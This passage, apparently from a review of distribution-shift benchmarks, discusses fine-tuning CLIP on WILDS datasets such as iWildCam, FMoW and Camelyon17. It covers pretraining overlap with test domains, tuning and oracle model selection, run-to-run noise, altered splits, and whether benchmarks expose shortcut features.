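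CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, encodes images with one network and text with another. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's encoding with those of the possible class names. This "zero-shot" approach works well on many ordinary photographs, but *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (2023) found that on WILDS it does worse than vision models trained for the task. Developers therefore fine-tune CLIP, which means continuing its training on the labeled data.

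Large fine-tuned networks have raised the iWildCam scores considerably. The table shows the top four leaderboard entries in 2023 and a later result from FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the kind of image-text matching used to pretrain it. ABSGD reweights the training examples, and "model soups" combines more than 70 fine-tuned models. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Method | Network | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
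|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSGD | ResNet-50 | 47.5 (1.6) | 33.0 (0.6) | 14.5 |
| ERM | PNASNet | 52.8 (1.4) | 38.5 (0.6) | 14.3 |
| ERM | ViT-L | 55.8 (1.9) | 41.4 (0.5) | 14.4 |
| Model soups | ViT-L | 57.6 (1.9) | 43.3 (1.0) | 14.3 |
| FLYP with ensembling | ViT-L | 59.9 (0.7) | 46.0 (1.3) | 13.9 |

From the first row to the last, the OOD score rises by 13.0 points while the gap shrinks by only 0.6. On the scale that Miller and colleagues use, a line through the ABSGD and model-soups results predicts an OOD score of 45.8 for FLYP, almost exactly the reported 46.0. With so few models and standard deviations of up to 1.9 points, the close match is partly luck. Still, the newer models recognize species better on familiar and new cameras alike, and the table contains no evidence that a change of camera affects them less.

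That is still a large improvement for a conservation project, because FLYP scores nearly as high at unfamiliar cameras as the 2021 ERM baseline did at familiar ones (47.0).

The gains on the satellite images are smaller. Li and colleagues found that their CLIP-based model beat networks pretrained on ImageNet by only five to seven points on the later African images. When Miller and colleagues trained only a new final layer on CLIP's features, the models stayed close to the FMoW line. The same approach put models above the line for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Miller and colleagues suggest that the web pictures CLIP learned from include many such objects but few satellite images.

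Fine-tuning can also remove some of the robustness that pretraining provides. Miller and colleagues cite a study on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which models became more accurate during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness. Many recent methods try to prevent this by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original one. They minimize

average label loss + λ × (distance from the pretrained model)

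Some of these methods measure the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained models by comparing their weights, and others by comparing their features or outputs. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* that these methods do not improve robustness consistently across versions of CLIP. Their own method randomly alters the training images and penalizes differences between the two models' predictions on the altered images. It also penalizes differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions on an image and on its altered version.

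In their ImageNet experiments, this improved both ID and OOD performance for every version of CLIP they tested. It may not do the same on WILDS, because staying close to the original predictions helps most when those predictions are good, and zero-shot CLIP is comparatively weak there. The altered images are also meant to stand in for the new domain, but generic alterations do little to imitate a new camera site.

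### Whether pretraining included the test domains

A camera trap counts as unseen only if the model's pretraining data included no pictures from it. CLIP's training images came from the web, and outsiders cannot inspect them. The iWildCam photographs have been available since the 2020 competition and the FMoW images since 2018, so some overlap is possible. Exact copies are probably rare, because CLIP was trained on captioned images and neither dataset has captions.

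Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that even ordinary pretraining on ImageNet may leak information about the test data. This concern also applies to the official WILDS baselines for camera traps and land use, which start from ImageNet weights.

How serious the overlap is depends on its form. Copies of labeled test images would invalidate a score. Unlabeled pictures from a test camera would turn the task into adaptation, which is legitimate but easier. Pictures of the same species from other places are broader training data. They would be useful in a real project, but they make it hard to attribute the result to the fine-tuning method.

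If the pretraining data are public, developers can search them for copies of test images, as Fergus did with the British camera-trap data. They can also test on photographs taken after the pretraining data were collected. To isolate the effect of a fine-tuning method, they need a baseline that starts from the same pretrained weights.

### Tuning and chance

A new method may appear better than the baseline only because it was tuned more. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training settings raised baseline scores by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. Augmentation can also raise them. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 70.3% in the original paper and 82.0% with the augmentation used in WILDS 2.0. A method that scores 80% with this augmentation is therefore worse than its proper baseline, even though it beats the published 2021 figure by almost ten points.

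The same paper found that choosing settings separately for each metric was crucial on both iWildCam and FMoW. A model selected for average accuracy may have poor worst-region accuracy, so researchers should state which metric they used for selection. If they selected a different model for each metric, there may be no single model that achieves all the scores in a row of their results table. The paper also found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam, so even a properly selected model can have mediocre test performance.

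Choosing settings by their test scores, which Yu and colleagues call oracle model selection, is a more serious error. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good settings whose scores vary only by chance. The best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average. For ERM on Camelyon17, where the standard deviation is 6.4 points, this produces an apparent gain of about ten points without any real improvement.

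Chance can also mislead when the selection is honest. If each method has n runs and both have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

s × √(2/n)

On Camelyon17, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 5.2 points with three runs of each and 2.9 points with ten. A six-point gain is about two standard errors with ten runs but slightly more than one with three, which shows why the rules call for ten. For FMoW's worst-region accuracy, where ERM's standard deviation was 1.3 points, three runs give a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence of an improvement.

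These calculations cover only the randomness of training. More runs make the average more precise for the same test hospital, but they do not show whether the method would win at another hospital.

### Altered and misdescribed splits

Two papers can report results under the same dataset name but use different test sets. The table gives the official test sets for six of the datasets and the separate ID sets that the WILDS package supplies.

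| Dataset | Official test set | Size | ID sets supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 48 new cameras | 42,791 photographs | validation and test |
| Camelyon17 | one new hospital | 85,054 patches | validation only |
| FMoW | images from 2016 onwards, all regions | 22,108 images | validation and test |
| PovertyMap | four or five new countries in each of five folds | about 4,000 images per fold | validation and test |
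| Amazon | 1,334 new users | 100,050 reviews | validation and test |
| CivilComments | comments on other articles, same identities | 133,782 comments | none |

For datasets with unseen domains, the WILDS package calls the OOD sets "val" and "test" and the ID sets "id_val" and "id_test". A researcher who assumes that "val" comes from the training distribution, as it does in most machine-learning datasets, will mislabel the results.

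The official FMoW split holds out years, so if a paper describes FMoW as a test on unfamiliar countries, its authors have either changed the split or misunderstood it. If a paper keeps only the most common classes of iWildCam, it removes the rare species that macro F1 is meant to weight equally with common ones. Such changes can suit a particular study, but the resulting scores are not comparable with the official ones.

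Some papers discussed earlier depart from the official data in ways that are easy to miss. The LADDER experiments used only about a quarter of the official iWildCam training cameras. Kuhn and Buettner mention an extra training hospital for Camelyon17. This may be only an error in their description, but if they also trained on the validation hospital, their task was easier than the official one.

*Accuracy on the Line* does not use the standard iWildCam evaluation. To reduce label errors, Miller and colleagues scored only frames that were labeled empty or in which MegaDetector was at least 95% confident it had found something. This raised R² by only one or two percentage points, but it means their macro F1 scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

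The version of a dataset can also matter. The first release of iWildCam in WILDS assigned photographs from the training cameras to the ID test set at random, so frames from the same burst could end up in both training and test. Version 1.1 of the package split them by date instead. When Miller and colleagues used the old version, fine-tuned models all had high ID scores but very different OOD scores, probably because many of the ID test frames closely resembled training frames. ID scores from the first release are therefore likely to be too high, which makes the drop at new cameras look larger than it is.

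### Whether the benchmark can expose shortcuts

Some researchers doubt that benchmarks like WILDS can show whether a model relies on spurious features, such as the background behind an animal, because those features may still work fairly well in the test domains. Suppose the background alone identifies the species in 90% of the training photographs, while the visible parts of the animal identify it in 75% of photographs everywhere. If the background is right 80% of the time at new cameras, a model that uses only the background scores 80% there and beats one that uses only the animal. The test reveals the reliance on background only if the background is right less than 75% of the time at the new cameras.

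A strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can therefore be a sign that the test rewards a shortcut. It does so if relying more on the background raises accuracy at both familiar and new cameras. If the shortcut failed badly enough at new cameras, the models that relied on it most would have high ID accuracy and low OOD accuracy.

*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, makes a related criticism of FMoW. Label frequencies differ between Africa and the other regions, so a model could learn to associate certain places with certain kinds of building. But the test images are from later years, and the split does not reverse the correlations in the training data. Waterbirds contains deliberate spurious correlations but has no unseen domains. *Spawrious* is designed to test spurious correlations and unseen domains together.

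The criticism is correct about what a WILDS score can prove, but the score is still useful. Koh and colleagues chose splits that resemble real deployments, where a background that is right 80% of the time is a useful clue. An ecologist has no reason to prefer a model that ignores it and makes more mistakes. But the same clue may fail in the place where a later project works, and nobody could tell this from a good score on the 48 test cameras.

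An upward line does not prove that a test rewards shortcuts, because differences in overall model quality could produce one even if every model loses accuracy by relying on the background. The models in *Accuracy on the Line* range from simple classifiers to large networks, and the large networks may be better at using both the animal and the background. A weak line is also not enough to show that a dataset exposes shortcuts. Camelyon17 has the weakest line of the three, but a test set drawn from only ten slides could also produce that result.

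Showing that a method makes a model ignore the background takes more than a higher iWildCam score. Researchers could paste the same animals onto backgrounds from other cameras and report how often the model's answer changes.
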